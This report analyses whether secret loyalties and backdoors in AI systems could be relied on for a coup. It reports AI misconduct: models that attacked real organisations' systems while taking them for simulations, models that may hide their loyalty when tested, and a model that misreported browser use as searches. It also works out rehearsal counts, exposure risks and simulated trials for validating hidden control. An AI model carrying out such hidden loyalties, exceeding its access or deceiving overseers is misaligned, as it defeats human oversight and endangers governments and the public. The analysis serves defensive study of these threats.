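# Reliability of never-tested latent AI control at the moment of a power grab

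## Latent AI control and the argument that it cannot be relied on

Someone has latent control of an AI system if they have a hidden ability to direct it and leave that ability unused until they need it. The idea comes up mostly in writing about coups. As governments and armed forces hand more of their work to AI systems, someone who could secretly command those systems might seize power with very few human helpers. The argument against relying on latent control is that its holder cannot test it in the real world without some risk of revealing it, so they would begin a power grab with a mechanism that nobody has run under those conditions.

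In this report, the principal is the person or group that the hidden control serves. An operator is anyone who legitimately runs, supervises or can switch off the system, from a military commander to a technician at the company that built it. The principal intends the hidden behaviour to start in response to a trigger, which is a signal or situation such as a code phrase or a date. Operators do not know that the control exists, which distinguishes it from the open authority that a general or minister has over the same machines.

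### Secret loyalties

The form of latent control that researchers discuss most is the secret loyalty, which is trained into an AI model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) applies the term to a model whose outputs or actions serve a specific actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, when nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The paper distinguishes secret loyalties from overt ones, such as a directive in the published document that describes how a model should behave, because the public, the market and governments can see an overt loyalty and push back. It also distinguishes them from emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that arises in training without anyone intending it. A secret loyalty has a beneficiary, so an investigator can at least list suspects.

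Latent control and secret loyalty overlap but are not the same. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson describes several possible attacks in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). A password might make a model start pursuing a hidden goal, which would be both a secret loyalty and latent control. A password might instead only remove the model's safety guardrails, so that it helps with whatever instructions follow. This is latent control without loyalty, since the model would serve anyone who had the password. Or the model might pursue its hidden goal all the time, without needing a password. Such a model is loyal but only partly latent, because it already serves its principal in small ways and only the seizure of power is untried.

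Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions that Kwon and colleagues use to classify secret loyalties. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty activates. It runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model continuously assessing its situation. Action breadth runs from a single act that the attacker specifies in advance to acts that the model chooses using its own judgement.

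The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* gives the example of a model that inserts vulnerable code whenever a prompt mentions the year 2026, which is at the narrow extreme on both dimensions. This is an ordinary backdoor, in which the attacker trains the model to link a chosen trigger to a chosen behaviour. The model doesn't need to represent whom the behaviour benefits. A model at the broad extreme has been trained only to pursue a general goal, advancing the interests of some person X. It has to represent who X is and what X wants, assess whether the situation offers an opportunity and how likely detection is, and then find a suitable action that nobody specified in advance.

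Many cases lie in between. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts for one politician when a user expressed views that leaned that way, and to behave as normal assistants otherwise. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, compared with about 100 per cent for a backdoor with a fixed trigger.

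What a principal has to be sure of depends on where the mechanism lies on these dimensions. With a narrow mechanism, the principal must predict the circumstances of the power grab, because the trigger has to reach the right systems and an act chosen months or years earlier has to still be the right one. A broad loyalty can adapt to circumstances the principal never imagined, but it leaves the AI to decide when and how to act, and the principal has no short list of behaviours to check.

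### The claim under dispute

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest statement of the view that the sceptics oppose. It considers AI far more capable than that of 2025 and describes an indirect route to a coup. The head of an AI company replaces most of the staff with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors. In time the company's AI designs military equipment and passes the loyalty on to drones and robots, which the armed forces test, approve and deploy. Once they are in wide use, according to the paper, military AI systems "could be ordered at any time" to carry out a coup for their principal.

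The report illustrates this with a short fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into one project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into everything the project makes. Outside organisations test the systems but do not find the hidden loyalty, because the project's abilities are ahead of everyone else's. The military comes to depend on drones, tanks and communication networks that are all loyal to Reeves. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. Military leaders cannot cancel the robots' orders or stop the robots from carrying them out, and Reeves declares himself head of state.

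Reeves never tests the mechanism in the story, yet it works the first time, on several kinds of equipment at once, against people who would certainly stop it if they could. The scenario is presented as an illustration, so it would be unfair to read it as a forecast. But the phrase "at any time" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the principal could issue the order whenever they liked, which is true of any working backdoor, or it may mean that the order would succeed whenever they issued it. A coup requires the second, which is the claim the sceptical argument disputes.

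Parts of the report support each side of that question. It notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a mechanism that worked in only part of an army might be enough. But it also recommends that autonomous weapons have hard-coded, human-controlled off-switches and come from several independent suppliers. Both would be pointless if nobody could ever stop secretly loyal machines once they had started.

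Military customers already argue with suppliers over who controls an AI model after delivery. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, reported in April that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk because it said the company was interfering in how the military could use its technology. Anthropic answered in a court filing that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them and no technical means of shutting them down, and that the Pentagon could test them beforehand. The dispute arose from Anthropic's openly stated limits on use, not from a secret loyalty. But such testing would do little to rule out the kind of model that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, which passes the tests and acts on a secret loyalty later.

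### The sceptical argument

The argument that such control cannot be relied on has no standard version. Parts of it appear in an interview, a research note and a few essays, mostly by people who take the threat seriously and mention the difficulty in passing. The combined argument is as follows.

1. A live rehearsal, meaning a trial of the hidden mechanism in the real systems and institutions where the principal intends to use it, risks exposure: someone able to stop the plan may discover it.
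2. Without a live rehearsal, the principal lacks evidence about how the mechanism will behave in the real conditions of the day.
3. A mechanism that nobody has tried in those conditions may fail to start, may do the wrong thing, or may start correctly and meet operators who countermand it.
4. So the principal cannot count on it.

The first three are empirical claims, and each could be true of one system and false of another.

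The risk that a live rehearsal will be exposed depends on what the operators record and whether anybody looks at the records. The consequences of exposure depend on who the principal is. A table of possible attackers in *AI Integrity* (2026) lists criminal prosecution for an insider, but only diplomatic repercussions and potential sanctions for a state. A foreign government might therefore accept a rehearsal that a company executive would not. Some plotters don't need to hide. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson contrasts a company head, who must keep the AI's loyalty secret, with a head of state who argues openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. Such a leader could presumably watch the systems obey in ordinary exercises, so the sceptical argument applies only to control that depends on concealment.

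Davidson's 2026 research note gives some support to the claim about missing evidence. He proposes experiments in which neither the attacking nor the defending team fully knows the situations a model will meet, because real attackers and defenders will also have incomplete information about future high-stakes situations. The problem gets worse over time because models change. A model compromised today will probably not be the one in use when the stakes are highest, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out, so the loyalty has to carry over to successors that do not yet exist. Developers also keep training their models after release. Anything the principal learned from a private trial, run on a copy or in a simulation out of the operators' sight, was therefore about an earlier system.

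However, "lacks evidence" can mean that the principal has none or that the principal has too little. Private trials yield some evidence, and separate tests of the parts and general knowledge of how trained behaviours carry over to new situations may also provide some. The argument therefore has to assume that such evidence, even taken together, is a poor substitute for a live rehearsal. Its proponents tend to leave this premise unstated. The premise is also empirical, and the argument probably depends on it more than on any other.

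The claim that an untried mechanism may fail is close to trivial without failure rates, or at least reasons to think they are substantial. Davidson, a lead author on the coup report, gave some reasons in the AXRP interview four months after the report appeared. He does not expect one general-purpose model to pilot every drone and robot. Instead, it would have to design hundreds of specialised systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment that interact in complicated ways, and keep them all under a small group's ultimate control while contractors reviewed the designs and a suspicious military looked for foreign tampering. He thought it might be "very hard to predict in advance whether that works". His doubt concerns the company's route to a coup described in the report, and it is in tension with the phrase "at any time".

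A passage in Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* comes closest to making the whole argument in print. Banerjee writes that in many cases an attacker would want to know whether the installation of a loyalty had succeeded. The attacker therefore needs the loyalty to be detectable to some degree, and defenders might find the same method of detection. Much as in the sceptical argument, the attacker struggles to have both secrecy and confidence. But Banerjee is writing about whether the loyalty is present in the model, which is easier to learn than whether it will work during the power grab. He sees some hope for defenders in the attacker's need for detectability, though he calls it a weak claim that installing a loyalty might also create a means of detecting it. He is not sceptical about the loyalty itself, and although he accepts that a trained loyalty might in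 principle spread into behaviour its principal never wanted, he sees little evidence so far that this will be much of an obstacle.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who accept the premises may draw any of three separate conclusions: that the mechanism will fail, that its owner cannot know whether it will work, or that its owner will be deterred from using it.

A mechanism that has never been rehearsed will not necessarily fail. The lack of rehearsal limits what the principal knows about the mechanism, but doesn't directly change how it behaves. The effect on reliability is indirect. People who rehearse find and fix faults, so an unrehearsed mechanism is likely to contain more faults than one its owner has tested and repaired. This makes failure more likely, but doesn't establish how likely it is.

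If the premises hold, they support the conclusion that the principal cannot know whether the control would work. Suppose a hidden loyalty would make a coup succeed nine times in ten, but everything its principal has been able to learn is compatible with any rate from two in ten to near certainty. The principal cannot count on the loyalty in any ordinary sense, yet the loyalty is still very dangerous. The principal's ignorance therefore protects other people only if it changes what the principal does.

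Whether it does so depends on how much risk the person will bear, what they stand to lose by waiting, and whether they have another way to power. A cautious executive with a comfortable life might never give the order, even if the mechanism would have worked. Someone who is overconfident or expects to be arrested next week may give it while knowing almost nothing about whether the mechanism works.

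## What a rehearsal would show and what it would risk

A principal could reduce that uncertainty by running live rehearsals, but each one would risk exposing the secret. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how many rehearsals the principal would need and how likely the secret would be to stay hidden through them.

### Fifty-nine successes in a row

Suppose each rehearsal either succeeds or fails, and the mechanism succeeds with a fixed probability R, its reliability. The probability of n successes in a row is then R^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that R is above 95 per cent, a principal needs an unbroken run of successes that a mechanism at or below that reliability would produce less than one time in twenty. A mechanism with a reliability of exactly 95 per cent would get through 58 rehearsals without a failure 5.1 per cent of the time, and through 59 rehearsals 4.8 per cent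 of the time, so the principal needs at least 59 successes in a row.

The general formula comes from Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on equipment that searches for hidden contraband. For confidence C, the smallest number of trials is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up,

and every one of them has to succeed.

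Let q be the risk of exposure in each rehearsal, and suppose that a single exposure ends the plan. The plan stays secret through n rehearsals with probability (1 − q)^n. If q is 1 per cent, the probability of staying secret through all 59 rehearsals is about 55 per cent, and if q is 5 per cent, it is about 5 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of reliability, also at 95 per cent confidence.

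| Reliability to show | Successes needed in a row | Secret survives if q = 1% | Secret survives if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 80% | 14 | 87% | 49% |
| 90% | 29 | 75% | 23% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% | 5% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% | less than one in a million |

Combining the two formulas gives a chance of keeping the secret of roughly (1 − C) raised to the power q/(1 − R). For a given level of confidence, this chance therefore depends on the ratio of the risk of exposure per rehearsal to the failure rate the principal will tolerate. A principal who wants to show 95 per cent reliability and have a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret needs q to be below about 0.18 per cent, or one exposure in 560 rehearsals.

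Even a mechanism that works 99 per cent of the time has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 rehearsals without a failure. If q is 1 per cent, the chance of finishing with no failure and no exposure is about 31 per cent. After one failure, the principal would need 93 rehearsals in all to reach the same confidence. Gilliam and colleagues give the example of a detector that is right in 29 of 30 trials. This result shows a reliability above 85 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but above 95 per cent with only 44 per cent confidence.

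A plotter may not need reliability anywhere near 95 per cent. Five successes are enough to show that the mechanism works more often than not, and at either level of risk the secret would probably not get out during those tests. The calculation is a problem mainly for a principal who wants to be nearly certain that the mechanism will work. A single success is weak evidence by itself, because at 95 per cent confidence it rules out only reliabilities of 5 per cent or less.

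### How far the trials resemble the day

Gilliam and colleagues assume that trials are independent and that the probability of success stays constant, and they warn that the calculation may otherwise be meaningless. Both assumptions are doubtful for latent control. If 59 drones obey the same signal on the same afternoon, those are not 59 independent trials, because the drones may share a model and a set of conditions. They could all fail together the following week.

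This can also work in the principal's favour. Software often behaves the same way in the same circumstances. If a hidden behaviour either always works or never works in a given situation, one success shows that it will work there again, and 58 repetitions add almost nothing. The principal would then do better to run a few rehearsals in very different situations. The number 59 applies to random faults and may be far too high for systematic ones.

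The trials also have to be representative of the real event. I think this condition is harder to meet, because extra rehearsals can't make up for unrealistic ones. On an ordinary day the operators are not alarmed, nobody is trying to cancel orders, and the communication networks are working. Fifty-nine successes on such days would show that the mechanism works under those conditions, but not that it would work during a power grab. Safety engineers have a similar problem. In *Testing and Maintenance*, Lundteigen and Rausand ask who would want to test the fire detectors on an offshore platform by starting a fire.

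The calculation also assumes that the principal starts with no evidence, although a principal would usually have some, for instance from trials on copies. Suppose that evidence were worth as much as 50 live successes. The principal would then need only nine successful live rehearsals to reach 59. The probability of keeping the secret through all nine would be 91 per cent if each carried a 1 per cent risk of exposure, or 63 per cent if each carried a 5 per cent risk. If the evidence were worth only five live successes, the principal would still need 54. The risk to secrecy therefore depends heavily on how well evidence from elsewhere carries over to the real systems.

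The risk of exposure is also unlikely to stay constant. A successful rehearsal produces an act that somebody may have to explain, while one in which nothing happens may leave little to notice. Excuses also become less believable with repetition. The German officers plotting against Hitler passed off their Valkyrie alert of 15 July 1944 as an exercise, which would have been hard to do every week. Because records last, an investigator may discover a rehearsal months afterwards. A principal who hears nothing cannot tell whether nobody noticed or somebody is quietly watching.

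The assumption that one exposure ends the plan is more realistic for some principals than for others. Banerjee argues that defenders need to catch a secret loyalty only once per principal, since a company can dismiss the culprit, lock them out and retrain the model. He makes an exception for states, which are hard to expel from a network or prosecute.

### Repairing the fault or calling off the attempt

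A trial does not by itself make a mechanism any better. Suppose a mechanism has a 70 per cent chance of being sound and a 30 per cent chance of containing a fault that would ruin the attempt. One rehearsal would reveal the fault for certain, at a 5 per cent risk of exposure. The principal's prospects then depend on what they do with the result:

- With no rehearsal, the attempt succeeds 70 per cent of the time and fails 30 per cent of the time.
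- If the principal rehearses and goes ahead regardless, it succeeds 66.5 per cent of the time. The rehearsal has added only a risk of exposure.
- If the principal rehearses and calls off the attempt when a fault appears, it still succeeds 66.5 per cent of the time, but the principal never launches an attempt that is bound to fail.
- If the principal can always repair the fault, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

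Most of the gain from a rehearsal therefore comes from repairing the faults it reveals, and not every principal can make repairs. In its table of attackers, *AI Integrity* lists direct access to training infrastructure for insiders, but only the poisoning of public datasets for terrorists. A terrorist group that found a fault would probably have to wait for a developer to train another model on poisoned data.

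Repairs also carry risks. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that engineers can introduce new faults while testing a device, repairing it or putting it back into service. Repairing an AI model would probably mean more training, which gives operators another chance to notice something and may change behaviour that earlier rehearsals had confirmed. Strictly speaking, the principal would then have a new mechanism and would have to count successes from zero again.

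### Failure on demand

The discussion so far has assumed that the mechanism stays the same from one rehearsal to the next. But a principal may wait years for an opportunity, and the mechanism may stop working in that time without anyone noticing. Safety engineers deal with this problem constantly, because much of their equipment sits idle until an emergency. A shutdown valve may stay open for years and then stick when it has to close, which engineers call failure on demand.

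The standard model, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, set out, assumes that hidden faults arise at a constant rate r. If nobody checks the device, the probability that it has failed by time T is

1 − exp(−rT).

If faults arise in a latent control at rate r, and engineers check it at regular intervals of length T and repair whatever they find, the average probability that it is in a failed state is about rT/2, as long as rT is small. This is because the chance that a fault arises during an interval is about rT, and a fault goes undetected for half the interval on average.

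If the device develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.1 a year, it has one every ten years on average. After three years without a check, the probability that it has failed is 26 per cent, and the average over those years is about 14 per cent. With yearly checks, the probability is about 10 per cent just before each check, and the average is about 5 per cent.

For a principal who chooses the day, the average matters less than the time since the last check. A check the evening before would remove most of the risk from faults that build up during the wait, but it would risk exposure just before the power grab. A principal who has to act on an unexpected opportunity, such as a sudden crisis, is more like the safety engineer, who does not know when the emergency will come.

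The rate of 0.1 is only an illustration. One component in Lundteigen and Rausand's examples develops hidden faults at a rate of about 0.018 a year, so it would pass about 56 yearly tests on average before failing one. Software does not wear out, but operators replace models, restrict access and retire equipment, so faults in latent control would probably cluster around these changes rather than arrive at a steady rate. If operators replaced a model once a year, and each replacement had a 10 per cent chance of losing the hidden behaviour, the chance of losing it within three years would be 27 per cent, almost the same as in the steady model.

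The formula also assumes that the device worked when it was installed, which a principal who has never tested it doesn't know. With a 30 per cent chance of a fault from the start, and further faults at a rate of 0.1 a year, the probability of failure after three years is 48 per cent. In this example, the risk of an original fault matters slightly more than the years of waiting, so a successful rehearsal soon after installation would remove much of the risk.

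### Checking part of the mechanism

Engineers can partly avoid the conflict between testing and normal operation. Fully closing a shutdown valve often means stopping the plant, which is expensive and carries its own dangers. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* describes an alternative called partial stroke testing, in which the valve moves perhaps 15 or 20 per cent of the way towards its closed position and then returns. This shows whether the valve is stuck without disturbing production.

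In Rausand and Lundteigen's worked example, such a test always reveals a valve that will not start moving, reveals 70 per cent of the cases in which the valve closes too slowly, and never reveals a valve that stops before it is fully closed or leaks once closed. Their figures imply that the test catches about 58 per cent of dangerous hidden faults, after weighting each fault by how common it is and reducing the total slightly because test results are not always trustworthy.

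*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, shows how much partial testing helps. It considers a valve with a dangerous fault rate of 0.016 a year, which the plant can test fully only once every four years. With full tests alone, the average probability that the valve fails when needed is 0.016 × 4/2, or 3.2 per cent. Adding a partial test every three months, which catches faults that account for 0.009 of the annual rate, lowers the average to 1.5 per cent. Running the partial test every hour would barely improve on this, because the faults it cannot reveal still contribute 1.4 per cent.

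The equivalent for latent control would be a check that the hidden behaviour is still present, without carrying out the act it is meant for. If such a check caught 60 per cent of faults and the principal ran it just before the attempt, the 26 per cent risk after three years would fall to about 11 per cent. But the 60 per cent figure comes from valves, and in an AI system a partial check would miss some of the most important faults, such as stopping halfway or giving way when operators intervene. The valve in HSE's example also gets a full test every four years, whereas a mechanism that is never rehearsed live would get its first full test during the power grab.

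Partial tests can also go wrong. Rausand and Lundteigen list a timer that fails to reset after the test, so that the valve unintentionally closes fully. For a principal, the equivalent accident would be a small check that set off the whole plan.

### Whether defenders could use the same check

Even a principal who avoids live rehearsals will probably want to check that the loyalty is there, and Banerjee hopes, in his May 2026 essay, that defenders might find the same check. Defenders might also learn to detect loyalties from the installation procedure. If they are at least as capable as the attacker and have at least as much computing power, they could run the attacker's procedure themselves, study the traces it leaves in a model and look for those traces elsewhere. They cannot do this with misalignment that arises by accident, because there is no attacker's procedure to copy. Banerjee calls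 his claim about learning from the procedure a weak one, since he says only that such detection is possible, not that it is likely.

The main difficulty is that the principal knows things defenders do not. Someone who has a backdoor's password can enter it and look at the output, a check that *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes as computationally simple. Defenders without the password have to search for it or look for side effects. One method, Neural Cleanse, looks for outputs that an unusually small change to the input can produce, since a backdoor often creates such a shortcut. Attackers have designed backdoors with varying triggers to evade this method.

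In their experiment, Lamerton and Roger could measure how often their models' loyalty appeared because they knew which users would set it off. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, auditors who could only query the models could not distinguish the loyal ones from ordinary ones at realistic levels of access, and questioning the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. For narrow loyalties, then, an attacker can have a usable test that gives auditors little help.

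The principal's advantage is smaller with a broad loyalty, because no single input confirms that a model will advance someone's interests across many situations. The principal would need many varied tests and a way to separate real favouritism from noise, and defenders could build similar tests for each person they suspect. Banerjee puts the number of high-priority suspects at about 25, with another 500 to 2,000 of lower priority if defenders include technical insiders at the leading AI companies. Testing for all of them would take a lot of work, but far less than trying every possible password.

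A broad loyalty may also be hard for its own principal to test. According to the same research agenda, models can sometimes recognise an evaluation, which makes auditors' results less reliable. A model that conceals its loyalty whenever it suspects a test might conceal it from the principal too. The principal could avoid this by giving the model a dependable way to recognise them, but then anyone who learned to imitate the principal could run the same test.

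## Private trials on copies and in simulation

A principal would need far fewer live rehearsals if they could learn the same things from copies of the model. An AI model is a file, so anyone who holds it can copy it, put the copy into an invented situation, watch what it does, and start again from the same point with one detail changed. None of this affects the model in service. A principal who would need 59 successes in a row from live rehearsals could run thousands of trials on copies instead.

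Human conspirators can't run private trials like these. If they sound out an officer about a coup, he will remember the conversation, so they can't ask him again as if for the first time, and he may report them. An officer who sincerely promises his support may also change his mind on the day, when he sees what everyone else is doing. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side and so act on what they expect other soldiers to do.

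In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman considered software that would closely emulate human brains and that its owners could copy cheaply. A blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, quotes him as saying that the copies' loyalty could be checked through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations, and direct observation of their software. The staged situations give an accurate picture only if the copies behave in them as they would in real ones.

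### What trials on copies can establish

Trials on copies are most informative about things that depend on the model and its inputs. They can show whether the model recognises its trigger, how often the behaviour starts when it shouldn't, and how well the model does each part of the job.

Lamerton and Roger measured recognition and selectivity in this way. For each model they prepared 200 conversations in which the loyalty should appear, 200 in which the user had not expressed the relevant views, and 100 in which a different politician stood to gain. One AI system wrote these conversations and others wrote the training data, so a model could not do well just by memorising that data. The 200 positive trials, a number that would be impossible in live rehearsals of a coup, were enough to estimate the activation rate within a range about 13 percentage points wide.

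Testing selectivity takes more trials, because a widely used model meets very many situations in which it should behave normally. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the hidden behaviour starts by mistake less than once in 100,000 conversations, a principal would need about 300,000 trials without a false start, which would mostly take computing time if run on copies.

The component tasks are also easy to try. A copy can pilot a simulated drone or coordinate simulated vehicles. A well-funded plotter might build replicas of real equipment, as the makers of the Stuxnet malware reportedly did.

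OpenAI has measured how well such trials predict a model's behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared these rates with the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from the previous model, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84 per cent of the time.

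The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The researchers predicted that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Changes in what users asked explained little of the largest errors. Most of the discrepancy apparently came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

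Nobody had deliberately trained these rare misbehaviours into the model, and a deliberately trained response to a trigger would probably be more stable. But the conditions for simulation were also unusually favourable, because the company was predicting its own model's behaviour in its own product from recent conversations of the same kind. A principal trying to predict how an AI will behave during a power grab has no earlier power grabs to replay.

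### What the simulation leaves out

Simulation gets harder when a model acts through tools, because the result of each action depends on the state of systems outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues write that reconstructing that state exactly may be impossible, but that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

They avoided much of this problem in software work by having a second AI model simulate the response to each action. They gave that model the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the judge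 picked the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time.

A plotter could presumably build an equally convincing simulation of routine work. But each of these aids is either a record of past events or access to something that already exists, and nobody has a record of how a particular general staff reacts when its own drones surround the parliament. The principal could have AI models play the generals, but the trial would then test the copy against the principal's guesses about how the generals would behave. If Singh is right, their behaviour also depends on what each of them believes about the others at that moment, which even they could not reliably predict.

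Davidson expects there to be many specialised military systems, which present a similar problem because a company executive might have copies of only some of them. The trial would also leave out any software that the armed forces have changed since delivery.

As with live rehearsals, repetition doesn't make up for poor realism. Suppose copies succeed in 99.9 per cent of trials, but the principal thinks there is a one in five chance that something missing from the simulation would ruin the real attempt. The chance of real success is then about 80 per cent. Ten thousand more trials might raise the 99.9 per cent slightly, but the chance of real success would stay at about 80 per cent.

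### The safe-to-dangerous shift

AI developers have a version of this problem when they test whether a model is safe to release. The test has to be safe, so they limit the model's ability to do harm. To be useful after release, the model needs some power to affect the world, which also lets it do damage. Researchers call this difference between testing and release the safe-to-dangerous shift. A model that can detect the shift might behave well in every test and badly after release. Developers can make their tests more realistic, but a test in which the model could do real harm would no longer be safe.

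Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligent AI, illustrate the problem in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. This would be a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job. As the country's real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, which is a very different temptation.

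Yudkowsky and Soares also consider deceiving an AI into believing that it has a decisive advantage. They object that being told about a weapon differs from having built one and understood it in detail. An AI that its developers can still fool is also weaker than the one they will eventually have to trust. To generalize from the weaker AI to the stronger one, the developers would have to rely on an untested theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable.

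These arguments concern developers who want to prevent a takeover, but a plotter who wants to cause one faces the same gap:

1. The principal wants to know what the model will do when it has real command of weapons or networks and the chance to use them against the government.
2. A private trial can't give a copy that command. If it did, it would be a live rehearsal or the coup itself.
3. The trial and the power grab therefore differ in at least one respect, which is whether the model's actions have real effects.
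4. Real effects produce evidence, such as alarms, delays and people who do unexpected things.
5. If the model's behaviour depends on that evidence, the result of the trial may not carry over.

The last step matters more for some mechanisms than for others. A backdoor with a fixed trigger responds to little except the trigger, so a copy that reacts to the right phrase in a trial will probably react to it during the real power grab. A trial is a much weaker guide to how a model with a broad loyalty will act, because the principal wants that model to judge for itself whether an opportunity is real.

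The plotter has one advantage over a developer, who has to allow for a model that is deliberately concealing its intentions. A principal who has trained a model to be loyal can hope that it will cooperate, and might tell the copy that this is a trial and ask it to behave as it would in the real power grab. But even a cooperative model may be wrong about what it would do, just as an honest soldier may be wrong about how he will behave under fire. And the principal can count on cooperation only if the loyalty is genuine, which is one of the things the trial is meant to establish. Bob's sponsor has more to worry about than his colleagues do, because Bob might play his part in the town and then lose his nerve in front of parliament, or he might take the country and keep it for himself.

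### Whether a model can tell a trial from the real thing

A 2026 proposal, *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, suggests a way to measure how visible the difference is between a safety test and dangerous real use. Developers can't safely let an untrusted model explore a dangerous setting to see whether it notices, so trusted human red-teamers, helped by AI tools, would take its place. They would work in two kinds of environment, one that imitates a safety test and one that is dangerous in the way that real use is, with access to the internet, coding tools and a computing cluster. The red-teamers would try to work out which was which, and could also train a classifier on labelled transcripts of their work. If they failed, this would be some evidence that a model of roughly human-expert ability would fail too.

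The proposal reports no experimental results. According to the proposal, language models can be better than people at inferring a text's origin from small clues, and a model might use this ability to decide where to look next, which the human team could not imitate. The proposal also lists three other limitations: the method would be expensive, it would not work for AI well beyond human experts, and it would not rule out scheming. A reader commented that a scheming model in a billion deployments could wait for the one situation that nobody could plausibly have faked, and that no affordable number of tests would cover it.

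That last difficulty is smaller for a plotter, who has to simulate only one occasion and may be able to choose it. But a plotter may get only one attempt, without the chance developers have to watch a model after release and correct what goes wrong. The method would not be much use to a plotter anyway, because it needs a setting that is dangerous in the same way as the real one, and building such a setting for a coup would come close to a live rehearsal.

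Models' ability to tell simulations from real use has been measured in situations less extreme than a power grab. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the UK's AI Security Institute, using a simulation of coding work inside an AI company. When the tasks were routine ones taken from the institute's records, the models could barely distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the tasks gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they compared rated the sessions as more test-like than real use.

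Souly and colleagues separate two kinds of clues that a model is being tested: those in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, and those in the task itself. Better simulation can remove clues in the environment, but a sufficiently unusual task will look like a test even in a well-built simulation. They add that this need not invalidate the results if the task would look equally like a test in real use.

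An order to seize the seat of government is so unusual that a model might reasonably suspect a test both in a private trial and in a real coup. The trial would then be realistic in at least this respect. But the principal would still need to know how the model behaves as evidence accumulates that the coup is real.

### Models that took the real world for a test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In two of the incidents, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real.

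The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly recognised only about 1 per cent of the evidence as real. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but earlier events in the session affected how it interpreted them. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

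This counts against the sceptical argument in one way, because the shift from safe to dangerous conditions did not by itself stop the models from continuing in the real world what they had started as an exercise. If a principal's model misclassified the power grab as another trial, it might perform just as it had in the private ones.

But other findings suggest that a principal could not rely on this. When Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident and added a line unambiguously stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model abandoned that route every time. Weaker hints made it more likely to acknowledge that the target might be real, but had no clear effect on what it did. An internal research model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the session from that moment, the model backed off within ten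 actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise covered it. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was prohibited cut the share of runs in which the model engaged with the target from about 69 to 23 per cent. A private trial that reproduced the equipment perfectly but left out the people objecting might therefore give a badly misleading result.

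As far as anyone knows, none of these models had a secret loyalty, and a model trained to serve a principal might react differently to the same evidence. Its behaviour in a simulation would still be hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated one kind of exercise in simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, but only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world. A principal who watched a copy carry out a simulated coup would have the same reason for caution.

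### The insider's advantage

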